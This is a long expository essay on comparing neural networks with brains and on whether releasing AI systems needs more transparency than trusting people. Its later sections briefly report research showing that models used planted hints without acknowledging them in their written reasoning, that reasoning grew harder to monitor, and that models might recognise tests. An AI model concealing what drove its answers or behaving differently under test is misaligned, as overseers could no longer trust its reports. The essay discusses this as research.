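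Representational similarity analysis compares a network with the brain without using regression. Researchers measure how different the brain's responses are for every pair of pictures, do the same for a layer of the network, and correlate the two lists. With 92 pictures, each list has 4,186 entries. If the brain and the network both respond similarly to a cat and a dog but very differently to a car, the lists will tend to agree, and researchers don't have to match units to neurons. The lists can also agree when the brain and the network respond to different features. If all the animals in the pictures are furry and all the vehicles are shiny, a network that responds to texture and a brain that responds to shape will group them the same way.

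### Trained on a task, tested on a brain

The method became influential through studies of vision. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) compared many networks and found that those better at categorising objects were also better at predicting the responses of neurons in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a high-level visual area in monkeys. Their best network explained about half of the explainable variance there, even though they used neural recordings only for the final regression. Its middle layers best predicted V4, an earlier visual area. *STSBench*, a 2026 dataset paper, reports that later studies extended the pattern to primary visual cortex, which early layers predict best.

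This result was exciting because the network had been given no information about what the areas do or their order. It suggested that the task of recognising objects had shaped both systems in the same way.

In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Schrimpf and colleagues applied the method to 43 language models and three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL predicted the recordings best, and in one dataset it accounted for 100% of the explainable variance. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict brain activity better, which the researchers took as evidence that prediction fundamentally shapes how people understand language. Networks with random weights also predicted the recordings surprisingly well, and the researchers suggested that the transformer architecture itself might make a network's computations more like the brain's.

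### What the language scores were measuring

The results depended on how the researchers chose the test sentences. In the dataset with the 100% score, people in a scanner read short passages, one sentence at a time. Schrimpf and colleagues chose individual test sentences at random, so the regression's training data usually included other sentences from the same passage.

Whether the test set contains single sentences or whole passages matters because brain signals drift slowly. Suppose the signal during a four-sentence passage is 5, 6, 6 and 5, and only the second sentence is in the test set. A model given only which sentences belong together can average the other three signals and predict 5.3, which is close to 6, without using the text. If the whole passage is in the test set, the model has no signals from that passage to average.

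Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, built a model like this and scored it on the same three datasets. With randomly chosen test items, it predicted brain activity about as well as GPT2-XL, or better, on all three. With whole passages, sentences or stories held out, its score necessarily fell to zero, while GPT2-XL's score fell but stayed above zero. Most of the 2021 conclusions no longer held when the data were split this way. Among models that take a word's context into account, those better at predicting the next word were no longer reliably better at predicting brain activity, and GPT2-XL's type of model lost its advantage.

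*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same datasets, explained why the untrained networks succeeded. In the reading data, each sentence's length and position in the passage accounted for 98% to 100% of what untrained GPT2-XL predicted. Even with random weights, the network's arithmetic gives each word's activity a slightly positive average, so the sum over a sentence's words grows with its length. The network also adds a distinct pattern to each word according to its position, so sentences at the same point in their passages have similar activity. The brain signal also varies with length and position, so a regression can use these two features of the network's activity to predict it.

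Trained networks know much more than this, but on these datasets it added little. Hadidi and colleagues tested how much of the variance explained by trained GPT2-XL they could explain with position, the rate at which words arrived and, for the passages, a fixed list of numbers representing each word's meaning regardless of context:

| Recordings | GPT2-XL's explained variance that simple features also explain | Where GPT2-XL reliably added something |
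|---|---|---|
| Passages, functional MRI, 10 people | Over 85% | About 3.4% of voxels |
| Sentences, electrodes on the brain, 5 people | Over 80% | About 4.7% of electrodes |
| Stories, functional MRI, 5 people | Nearly 100% | None of 60 regions |

The 100% figure also hid how small the effects were. When Feghhi and colleagues held out whole passages for testing, GPT2-XL explained only 3% to 4% of the variance in an average language voxel, before any correction for noise.

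This criticism convincingly corrects one famous study but is a weaker case against the field. In an open review of the preprint, the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase (*Open reviews*, 2025) agreed with the criticism but called the datasets odd and small, and pointed out that many laboratories had held out continuous stretches of data all along. Hadidi and colleagues say much the same in the published version. Of 28 studies they reviewed that used other recordings, only one had shuffled its test items. They add that a model that tracks position may be picking up a real part of understanding language, because activity in the electrode data rises through a sentence as the reader builds up its meaning. The table shows that the two explanations overlap, but not which one is right.

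### Do better models still get better scores?

Whether better language models also predict brain activity better depends on the data and on how capable the models already are. Hadidi and colleagues describe the wider literature as mixed but leaning towards yes, especially in studies where people listened to hours of natural stories. But AlKhamissi and colleagues followed models through training (in a 2025 conference paper discussed in *Language models resemble more than just language cortex*) and found that this relationship fades once a model predicts text better than people do. The models' match with the brain's language network rose as they learned grammar, and rose much less as they later gained knowledge and reasoning ability. Model size was also a poor predictor of the match once the researchers controlled for larger models giving the regression more activations to work with.

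In vision, networks that recognised objects better at first also matched neurons better, but this no longer holds. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks and found that larger networks and more training data kept making the networks' choices more like people's, while the match with neurons levelled off. This suggests that being good at recognising objects is not enough to make a network work like IT cortex.

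*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that language models predicted brain activity in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. The researchers then tested whether how unexpected each word was, or how compactly each layer represents the text, could explain why some layers predict brain activity better than others. Unexpectedness should matter if the brain and the model both predict upcoming words, but neither measure followed the pattern of scores across layers. The researchers suspect that the match mostly reflects the meanings of words, which any system that deals with language has to represent somehow.

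### "Mechanism implies match" and its converse

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that much of this research rests on a simple logical mistake. If a network worked as the brain does, it would predict brain activity, so when a network does predict brain activity, researchers conclude that it works as the brain does. This is like concluding that it has rained because the lawn is wet, when a sprinkler could have wet it. The one-bit adders show why the inference fails, since they give the same output for every input but use different methods.

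This is logically correct, but scientists rarely have proof, and a wet lawn is still some evidence of rain. How much evidence a match provides depends on how often networks with a different mechanism would also match. Bayes' rule, which showed how weak reverse inference can be, applies here too. Suppose we start with a 50% probability that a network shares the brain's mechanism, and a network with the right mechanism would get a high score 90% of the time. If networks with the wrong mechanism get high scores only 10% of the time, a high score raises the probability to 90%. If they get high scores 80% of the time, it rises only to 53%.

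The evidence suggests the second case is closer to the truth, at least for regression scores. Conwell and colleagues (2024) compared 224 vision networks and found that very different architectures and training tasks led to similar scores. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, trained networks directly on brain scans. One network predicted four visual areas through a single series of layers and developed the familiar order, with later areas matching later layers. Another, with a separate branch for each area, predicted the areas about as well but didn't develop that order. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't require the correspondence between layers and areas, which had looked like a discovery about the brain.

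In *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025), Avitan and Golan tested whether the model that best predicts a set of judgements is the one that produced them. They fitted 20 vision networks to 4.5 million human judgements about which of three objects was the odd one out. They then used each network in turn to generate artificial judgements, and fitted all 20 to those. Even with millions of judgements, the network that had produced them predicted them best less than 80% of the time. The regression was flexible enough to reshape a wrong network until it fitted better than the right one. Real brains are a harder case, because the right model is probably not among the candidates.

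Guest and Martin's argument also makes mismatches useful. If a model that shared the brain's mechanism would match its activity, then a clear failure to match is evidence against a shared mechanism.

### Networks that fail psychological tests

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) collected many such failures in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*. They object that brain benchmarks mostly use pictures in which many properties vary together. Psychologists instead change one property at a time to find out which ones matter.

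Geirhos and colleagues (2019) made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard image network, chose it about 22% of the time. In ordinary photographs, cats have both a cat's shape and a cat's fur, so a network that relies on fur can still predict the responses of a brain that relies on shape.

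Defenders reply that these are faults of particular networks, and some of the faults have shrunk. In 2023, Google researchers reported that a vision network with 22 billion weights classified images by shape rather than texture 87% of the time. This supports the defenders' reply about texture, but it also supports Bowers and colleagues' method, because a controlled experiment revealed a difference that the brain scores had missed and later showed when it had narrowed.

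The same dispute arises in research on reasoning. One study found that the number of words a language model writes while working through a problem predicts how long people take to solve it, and concluded that people and models reason in closely similar ways. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object that this treats a correlation as causal. Harder problems tend to take longer by almost any method, so the correlation could arise even if people and models reason differently.

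### The case for networks as explanations

The philosopher Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins, who led the 2014 study, give the most developed defence in a pair of papers called *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021). They accept that prediction alone isn't enough. On their account, a model explains a brain system if it can do the same task from the same raw input and its internal parts map onto the brain's parts at a suitable level of detail. They judge how close the mapping must be by how well one animal's brain maps onto another's. No two monkeys have matching neurons in IT cortex, so it would be unreasonable to demand a closer match from a network than from a second monkey.

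Cao and Yamins also explain why a match between a network and a brain might be informative. The harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it, which they call the contravariance principle. If only a few kinds of system can recognise thousands of objects from any angle, then a network and a brain that can both do this are likely to have something important in common.

The principle is plausible, but nobody can count the solutions to a task like object recognition, and the levelling-off in vision scores suggests that there are enough to weaken Cao and Yamins's argument. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* challenges the principle more directly. Its researchers trained language models to predict brain activity badly while still predicting text well, so a model can be good at predicting text without resembling a brain in this way. A supporter of the principle could answer that predicting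 text is still too easy a task, and that such models might fall behind on a wider range of abilities. To check for this, the researchers compared the models on more than 200 other tasks.

Networks may be better at explaining why a brain area is organised as it is. Dobs and colleagues (2022) trained one network to recognise both faces and objects, and it largely separated the two tasks without being told to. Removing the units that mattered most for faces damaged face recognition much more than object recognition, and removing those that mattered most for objects did the reverse. This suggests that the brain's face area could exist because separate machinery is a good solution to the two tasks, without requiring an inborn plan for faces. Recordings alone can't provide this kind of explanation, but the network only shows what could have produced the face area, not what did.

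The same approach can test which task an area seems suited to. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared networks that had the same architecture but different training. In most of them, V4 matched a later layer than the primary visual cortex did. In a network with random weights, and in a few trained on tasks such as finding edges, both areas matched the same layer. The order therefore depended on what the network had learned. The untrained network was a good null model because it showed that the architecture alone didn't produce the order.

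### Pictures and sentences designed to drive the brain

A model that predicts responses to ordinary photographs may be relying on coincidental patterns in those photographs. A harder test is to design a new image with the model and predict how a neuron will respond to it. In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used a network to design images for particular recording sites in monkey visual area V4. The images looked like swirls and patches, and they typically produced responses about 40% stronger at their target sites than natural images had.

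Tuckute and colleagues (2024) did something similar with language, using GPT2-XL. They fitted it to the brain activity of five people reading 1,000 sentences, searched a large body of text for sentences that should produce unusually strong or weak responses, and showed these to new people in the scanner. The "strong" sentences produced responses about 86% above the average, and the "weak" ones about 98% below it. All the sentences were six words long and stood alone, so neither length nor position in a passage could explain the difference. GPT2-XL can therefore capture something about language that affects the brain's response, even if its predictions in the older datasets relied on something else.

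These experiments are much stronger tests than scoring a model on held-out photographs, but both test whether the model correctly predicts which inputs produce which responses. Walker and colleagues (2019) trained a network only on recordings from neurons in the visual cortex of mice, then used it to design pictures that strongly excited those neurons. Researchers can therefore use a network to excite a neuron even if the network hasn't learned the animal's task, let alone the method the animal uses.

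### Prediction versus understanding

Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher of neuroscience, thinks accurate prediction can make understanding harder. In *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (2020), she follows the philosopher Henk de Regt in calling a theory intelligible if scientists can see roughly what follows from it without doing exact calculations.

One of her examples is decoding movement from the motor cortex. The oldest method assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction and fires less the further a movement departs from it. To predict a movement, researchers draw an arrow for each neuron in its preferred direction, make it longer the faster the neuron fires, and add up the arrows. If a neuron that prefers "down" has an arrow of length 3 and one that prefers "left" has an arrow of length 1, anyone can see without a computer that the predicted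 movement is mostly down and slightly to the left. Researchers used this method for nearly three decades, even though its assumptions about the neurons are false. An artificial network later did better than the best of the simple methods, but its builders couldn't say how it relates firing to movement.

Chirimuuta found the same progression in models of the retina and visual cortex. She argues that the simple models are intelligible because they leave out most of what the neurons do, and that restoring this detail makes the networks accurate but harder to understand, so the progression isn't just a result of immature tools. On her view, scientific understanding often depends on such idealisations and doesn't require literally true descriptions.

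She limits the claim to networks that researchers use as flexible formulas, without suggesting that the layers correspond to anything in the brain. For the kind of network that Yamins and DiCarlo study, she says only that the trade-off affects some aspects of the work. The trade-off isn't universal, since short formulas very accurately describe the network that adds on a circle. But that network's task has a short mathematical description, which the visual cortex's task probably lacks.

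The question has become more pressing with foundation models, large networks trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses. *From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) discusses two that appeared in *Nature* that year. One predicts the activity of neurons in the mouse visual cortex, even for new animals and new kinds of video. The other, Centaur, predicts people's choices in a wide range of psychology experiments. Serre and Pavlick think both could be very useful, for instance for trying out experiments on a computer first, but they warn against replacing one black box with another that is about as complicated.

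Models that predict brain activity have been compared to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions well using circles upon circles around the Earth. More recently, a network trained on simulated orbits predicted them accurately but failed at related physics problems, so it had apparently not learned the law of gravity that generated the orbits. Centaur, a model that predicts people's choices in experiments, has a similar weakness. When critics removed the task description from some experiments, Centaur could still predict the choices from patterns in earlier ones, although no person could do the task that way.

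### What would turn a match into an explanation?

A high score would mean more if rival models got low ones. Researchers can separate the models by choosing stimuli on which they disagree, as Geirhos and colleagues did with shape and texture, instead of more photographs on which they all agree. *Only Brains Align with Brains* proposes a stricter test, which compares how each brain area relates to all the others, because a network could predict every area separately and still get the relations between them wrong. Current networks do badly on this test. Failed predictions can be as informative as successful ones. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* examined the brain activity that GPT2-XL failed to predict while people read or heard stories, and found that much of it involved social and emotional understanding and physical common sense. Extra training on those subjects improved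 the model's predictions.

Researchers also have to find out how the network does what it does, because they can't check a brain for a mechanism they can't describe. Serre and Pavlick give an example. In some language models, adding a certain pattern to the activity for "good" makes the model produce "bad", and the same pattern turns other words into their opposites. If the human brain organises meanings in a similar way, the difference between its responses to "good" and "bad" should resemble the difference for other pairs of opposites. Researchers could test that with recordings, but they would have to alter the brain's activity to show that it uses the pattern.

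Researchers can also intervene on the model. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, suggests treating AI models as biologists treat flies and mice, as systems to disturb and alter in order to learn about another system. For this to explain a brain, changes to the model must have the same effects as the matching changes to the brain. If a layer stands for V4, removing some of its units should cause the same errors as silencing the matching part of V4, and retraining the network should change it as learning changes the animal. Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026), in *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, tested the prediction about learning. They compared IT cortex in monkeys that had learned to recognise certain objects with networks trained similarly, and found that the networks predicted how the cortex had changed.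 The models of fly vision passed a similarly demanding test, but their builders started from the fly's wiring.

Experiments like these are feasible for vision, where researchers can record from a monkey, silence part of its brain and train it for months. They are much harder for language, which no other animal has. Most of the evidence on language comes from brain scans, and researchers can rarely intervene directly except in patients who already have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

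## If people are trusted without a look inside the brain, why ask more of AI?

On 30 May 2024, Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, interviewed Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who joined the AI for Good summit in Geneva by video link. Thompson recalled Altman saying a year earlier that he would worry less about AI if people could understand what happens inside it, and asked whether OpenAI had solved that problem. Altman said it certainly hadn't. Thompson then asked whether that was a reason to stop releasing more powerful models.

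According to the machine-made transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024), Altman told Thompson that "we don't understand what's happening in your brain at a neuron-by-neuron level". He said people still know that Thompson can follow some rules, and they can ask him to explain why he thinks something. Altman added that people knew a great deal about how OpenAI's systems behave and generally considered them safe and robust.

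The headline of Inquirer's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI doesn't understand how AI works* (2024) presented Altman's remarks as an admission of ignorance, but he was also making a claim about what kind of understanding matters. In Harvard Magazine's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Speaks About AI at Harvard* (2024), published the same month, he said that people could understand these systems "in important ways", even if it might not be feasible to fully understand how ChatGPT produces its outputs.

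His reply to Thompson amounts to this argument:

1. Nobody understands a person's brain neuron by neuron.
2. People are still right to trust one another, because a person can follow rules and explain their thinking.
3. AI systems can also follow rules and explain their answers.
4. Whatever justifies trusting a person also justifies trusting an AI system.
5. So a company can release a model without understanding what happens inside it.

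Altman's argument assumes that the same grounds for trust apply to people and machines, though he never said so. Later in the interview, he said he tries to think of AI as "an alien intelligence" and not to project human traits onto it, which makes that assumption harder to accept.

### The double-standard debate

Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan had made the best-known academic version of a similar argument in 2019, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, a paper about programs that help decide matters such as who gets parole or cheap insurance. In 2018, a committee of the British House of Lords had said that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on people's lives unless it could fully explain its decisions. Zerilli and his colleagues objected that nobody asks this of a judge. A judge gives reasons, but they don't reveal what happened in the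 judge's brain and may not be the real ones. Appeal courts are also reluctant to overturn a judge's view of whether a witness was believable.

Zerilli and his colleagues took their standard for a good explanation from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of explaining behaviour, by a thing's physical make-up, by its design, or by its beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday night because she spent too much last week and is saving for a house, her beliefs and desires explain her decision, and a description of her neurons would only make it harder to understand. Zerilli and his colleagues think automated decisions should be explained in this everyday way. For instance, an insurer might tell a driver that she would have got the cheapest rate if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night.

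They support a right to an explanation, and they want strict checks wherever the stakes are high, whether a person or a machine decides. They also accept that a higher standard might be right for machines that could become much more accurate and less biased than people. Their conclusion is narrower than Altman's. It concerns how to explain particular decisions, and it doesn't show that a company may release a general-purpose system without understanding it.

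Günther and Kasirzadeh replied with two arguments for a double standard. The first starts from the 2018 crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor had sent the Boeing 737 Max's stability system the wrong angle, and the system pushed the nose down. In everyday terms, the system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. That description is accurate, but it omits what the engineers most needed to know, which is that the design relied heavily on a single sensor. The second argument is that people are responsible for the designs they choose, and can inspect and change those designs far more easily than a brain.

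Their other argument is that some networks have no beliefs or reasons that anyone could cite. A network that detects dogs in photographs might rely on a feature like this, where each x is the colour value of one pixel:

x₁⁷ × (1 ÷ x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

Nobody can translate this into a belief about dogs. An everyday explanation would at best approximate what the network does, and nobody could check how closely. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that for such networks people have to use explanations of the design instead.

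The aircraft example is convincing, but engineers had written that system and could read it. For a large trained network, we lack an explanation of the design. The argument about dogs has the same problem, since calling a formula a design explanation doesn't make it much more useful if nobody can interpret it. Both arguments give good reasons to want an explanation of how a network works, but they don't show how to get one.

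The philosopher Scott Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants for the sake of argument that AI is no more opaque than people are. He denies that this makes the concern about AI mistaken, because the concern depends on what the hidden processes might lead to. The processes behind human decisions evolved slowly, are much the same in everyone, and won't lead anyone to turn the universe into paper clips (a standard example of an AI following its instructions disastrously). AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data. Hill similarly argues that people will go on being racist in fairly predictable ways, whereas an AI system might invent new ways of being racist and hide them better.

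Hill adds that if new kinds of humans appeared who varied as much as AI systems do, and who might be as indifferent to everyone else, we shouldn't entrust decisions to them either. He applies the same standard to humans and AI, and AI currently does worse by it. Human decision-making hasn't been very safe either, given the history of war, but people know roughly what other people are capable of and have built institutions with that in mind. This seems to me the most damaging reply to Altman, because it would still hold if models explained themselves as well as people do.

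### Why people seem easier to understand

*The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) tested one reason why opaque people might worry us less than opaque machines. In three online experiments with about 400 participants each, some people read about a judge predicting whether a prisoner would reoffend, a recruiter assessing video interviews, or a radiologist looking for arthritis in scans. Others read about an algorithm doing the same job. Everyone rated how well they understood the way the decision is made, from 1 to 7. Half first had to explain the process in detail, which tends to make people notice how little they know.

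| Who decides | Average rating without explaining first | Average rating after explaining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 | 2.13 |
| Algorithm doing the judge's job | 3.96 | 3.03 | 0.93 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 | 2.18 |
| Algorithm doing the recruiter's job | 4.15 | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 | 1.75 |
| Algorithm doing the radiologist's job | 3.17 | 2.61 | 0.56 |

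Having to explain the process lowered people's confidence about both, but more so for the human. This extra drop was statistically reliable in all three experiments but small, accounting for 2% to 3% of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained.

Bonezzi and his colleagues suspected that people imagine how they would make a decision themselves and assume others do the same. They told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to predict reoffending, and told others that it is very hard. Participants rated their understanding before and after explaining how a judge or an algorithm makes the prediction. Among those told it was easy, ratings fell by 1.38 for the judge and 0.72 for the algorithm, a gap of 0.38 standard deviations. Among those told it was hard, ratings fell by 0.48 and 0.91, with no reliable difference between the two. People's confidence that they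 understood the judge therefore depended partly on their confidence in themselves. In another experiment, the gap between a radiologist and an algorithm was 0.42 standard deviations, but it disappeared when people first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist or an algorithm.

This is good evidence that people overrate their understanding of human decisions. But the experiments measured only how well people thought they understood, so they don't show whether people and algorithms are equally hard to understand. Bonezzi and colleagues largely assume that they are. Even after trying to explain, people rated their understanding of the recruiter at 3.74 and of the algorithm at 2.94. Some of that remaining gap may be justified, since having a similar mind does give people some information, though unreliable, about how someone else decides.

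### Can people explain themselves?

Altman's argument also depends on people being able to say why they think something. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices, and that their explanations are plausible guesses. In one of their demonstrations, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it mattered.

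In a study of what they called choice blindness, Johansson and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, used sleight of hand to give them the picture they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People pointed out the swap in only 13% of these trials. In most of the others they gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people notice the swap but say nothing, perhaps because they think they pressed the wrong key, don't care, or hesitate to accuse the experimenter. The researchers ran computerised versions with 64 people and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened after a swap whether or not people mentioned it. The paper calls this evidence conclusive, which is too strong, because a pupil might widen without the person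 becoming aware of anything, and only 11 people in the first experiment provided data on unreported swaps.

Other experiments suggest that the original figure exaggerates how little people notice. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, a study of eyewitness identification, people detected 18.9% of the manipulations at once but 60.9% at some point. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, altered some of the ratings that 88 people had given to faces. People missed about 41% of the alterations, but when later asked to recall their original ratings, they gave the altered one in only 3% of trials. So people seem to remember their choices better than choice blindness suggests. Still, when someone notices the swap and defends the wrong picture anyway, the listener can't tell that the fluent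 reason they give didn't cause their choice.

The best recent evidence that people can explain themselves comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). People made 100 choices between pairs of homes that varied in nine ways, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The researchers calculated from these choices how much each feature had mattered to each person, then compared that with how much people said it had mattered. The average correlation was 0.80 in one experiment, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in an experiment with films. Many people had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the three figures only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

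Morris and colleagues also showed each person's choices to an observer, who could earn money by working out what had mattered to that person. The observers were less accurate than the people who had made the choices, so people apparently know something about their own decisions that their behaviour doesn't reveal. But the people choosing knew less about their method, since their reports of using shortcuts, such as looking at only one feature, were only weakly related to whether they had used them.

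These results can be reconciled with Nisbett and Wilson's. Morris and colleagues gave people a list of the features that could matter, whereas the shoppers had no reason to suspect that position mattered. People may be good at reporting what they deliberately weighed and bad at reporting influences they would never think of. Such reports are enough when a friend asks why you rented a flat, but they are less reassuring from a judge, because the biases a judge doesn't suspect are the ones a defendant most needs to know about.

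People's explanations can also be useful when they are wrong about the past. Some philosophers point out that giving a reason commits a person to it. A recruiter who rejects someone for lack of experience and then hires somebody with even less will have to explain the inconsistency to colleagues. In some choice-blindness experiments, people who had defended a face they originally rejected later chose it when they saw the same pair again. So an explanation that was false when someone gave it can become a fair guide to what they will do next.

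### Can language models explain themselves?

When researchers asked Claude how it had added two numbers, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which it hadn't used. It probably learned to explain addition from people's writing and learned to do addition separately.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can test whether that reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reports what produced the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a test much like the one with the stockings. Researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt, and the models used the hints but acknowledged doing so in only a minority of their written reasoning. Someone who reads the reasoning to catch a model cheating will therefore often miss it. The test doesn't show that the reasoning is mostly false, because a model that leaves out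 a hint may still describe its other steps correctly. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its newest model had become harder to monitor.

Other researchers have asked whether models know anything about themselves that an outsider couldn't work out from their behaviour, which is the question Morris and colleagues asked about people. According to the survey, the evidence is mixed. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and their results suggested that it had some knowledge of this kind. Song and colleagues found that a model's judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched the probabilities it gave those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

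In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), at Anthropic, altered a model's internal activity and tested whether the model could detect the change. He made a pattern for capital letters by recording the model's activity on a text in capitals and subtracting its activity on a comparison text. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activity in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have revealed the answer.

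Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, the most capable models in the study, succeeded about 20% of the time when Lindsey chose the best layer and strength for the injection. He describes the ability as highly unreliable. The models also added details that he couldn't verify and that they may have invented, such as that the thought felt "overly intense". *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports a much smaller effect in an openly available model with 32 billion weights. When the researchers asked whether they had injected a concept, an injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. Better prompts made the effect much larger.

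Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. He inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and asked the model about it. The model said the word was an accident. But when he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's internal activity from before that reply, it accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended partly on that earlier activity, not just on the text.

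None of these experiments gave people and models the same task, so they can't show which explains itself better. Both can give a convincing account that leaves out something important. For Altman's purposes, self-explanation is therefore a weak reason to trust either, and other evidence matters more.

### Track records, courts and copies

Much of the other evidence for trust is stronger for people than for AI. Because human brains are so alike, we can learn a good deal about one doctor or driver from how others behave, and societies have had thousands of years to learn how people go wrong. A new AI model may differ from the previous one in ways nobody has discovered, and its track record may cover only a few months.

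A person also has something to lose. A doctor who lies about a decision can lose her licence or go to prison. Zerilli and his colleagues reply that penalties exist because people have motives to misbehave, and a machine without such motives doesn't need them. This is fair for a program that calculates an insurance premium, but less convincing for a system that learns to achieve a goal, because training may reward methods nobody intended. Courts can punish the company instead, but it will then need to find out what went wrong inside its system, as Boeing did.

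Copying makes a model's mistakes worse than a person's. Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 1% of applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three wrongly reject a given applicant is one in a million. If they all use the same model with the same information, the chance is one in a hundred. Zerilli and his colleagues answer that a supreme court's rulings also affect everybody. They do, but such courts usually publish their reasons, and lawyers spend years arguing about them.

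Copying also makes a model much easier to test. A researcher can give two copies the same loan application, changing only the applicant's name, and the second copy won't remember the first application. Nobody can test a human judge this way. Researchers can also put copies into simulated emergencies, and can record and alter the copies' internal activity. People's right to privacy would rule out most of this even if neuroscience made it possible.

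For a narrow task, all this testing could justify more trust in a model than in a person. Asking more of AI also isn't necessarily unfair, because we can reasonably expect a company to use evidence it can get, even if nobody could get the same evidence about its employees.

### A refused loan and a new model

How much someone needs to know about the inside of a system depends on why they need the explanation. Someone whose loan application is rejected needs to know the main reasons, what would have changed the result, and how to challenge it. A list of weights would be useless to them, so Zerilli and his colleagues are largely right about the level of detail an explanation needs.

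The reasons also have to be true, and a false explanation can sound right. Suppose a program that predicts reoffending relies on ethnicity, but a second program that explains its predictions cites age instead, because the two are correlated in the records. The explanations would correctly predict many of the decisions while hiding the discrimination. Rerunning the cases with only ethnicity changed could expose it. So even the person affected by a decision may depend on someone else having tested the system more deeply than she could.

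A company deciding whether to release a model has a different problem. It needs to know what the model will do in situations that nobody has tried, and the reasons for past answers say little about that. Testing helps, but only up to a point. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly:

3 ÷ n

After 3,000 perfect results, the model could still fail once in 1,000 uses. At ten million uses a day, that is up to 10,000 failures a day. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. The second assumption may be false if the model can recognise a test.

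Explaining how the model works internally could help fill this gap, but interpretability research can't yet rule out a fault that nobody has thought to look for. In the meantime, a developer can restrict what the model is able to do, monitor it, and let outsiders test it.

People with dangerous jobs face similar controls. Airlines require pilots to have licences, medical checks and simulator sessions, put a second pilot in the cockpit, and record the flight. They don't examine pilots' neurons or rely on pilots' explanations. Altman himself told Thompson that safety would need a package of measures, and that interpretability could help to make and verify safety claims. If so, a company that can't explain its model may still have a case for releasing it, but the other measures must be strong enough for the harm the model could do.
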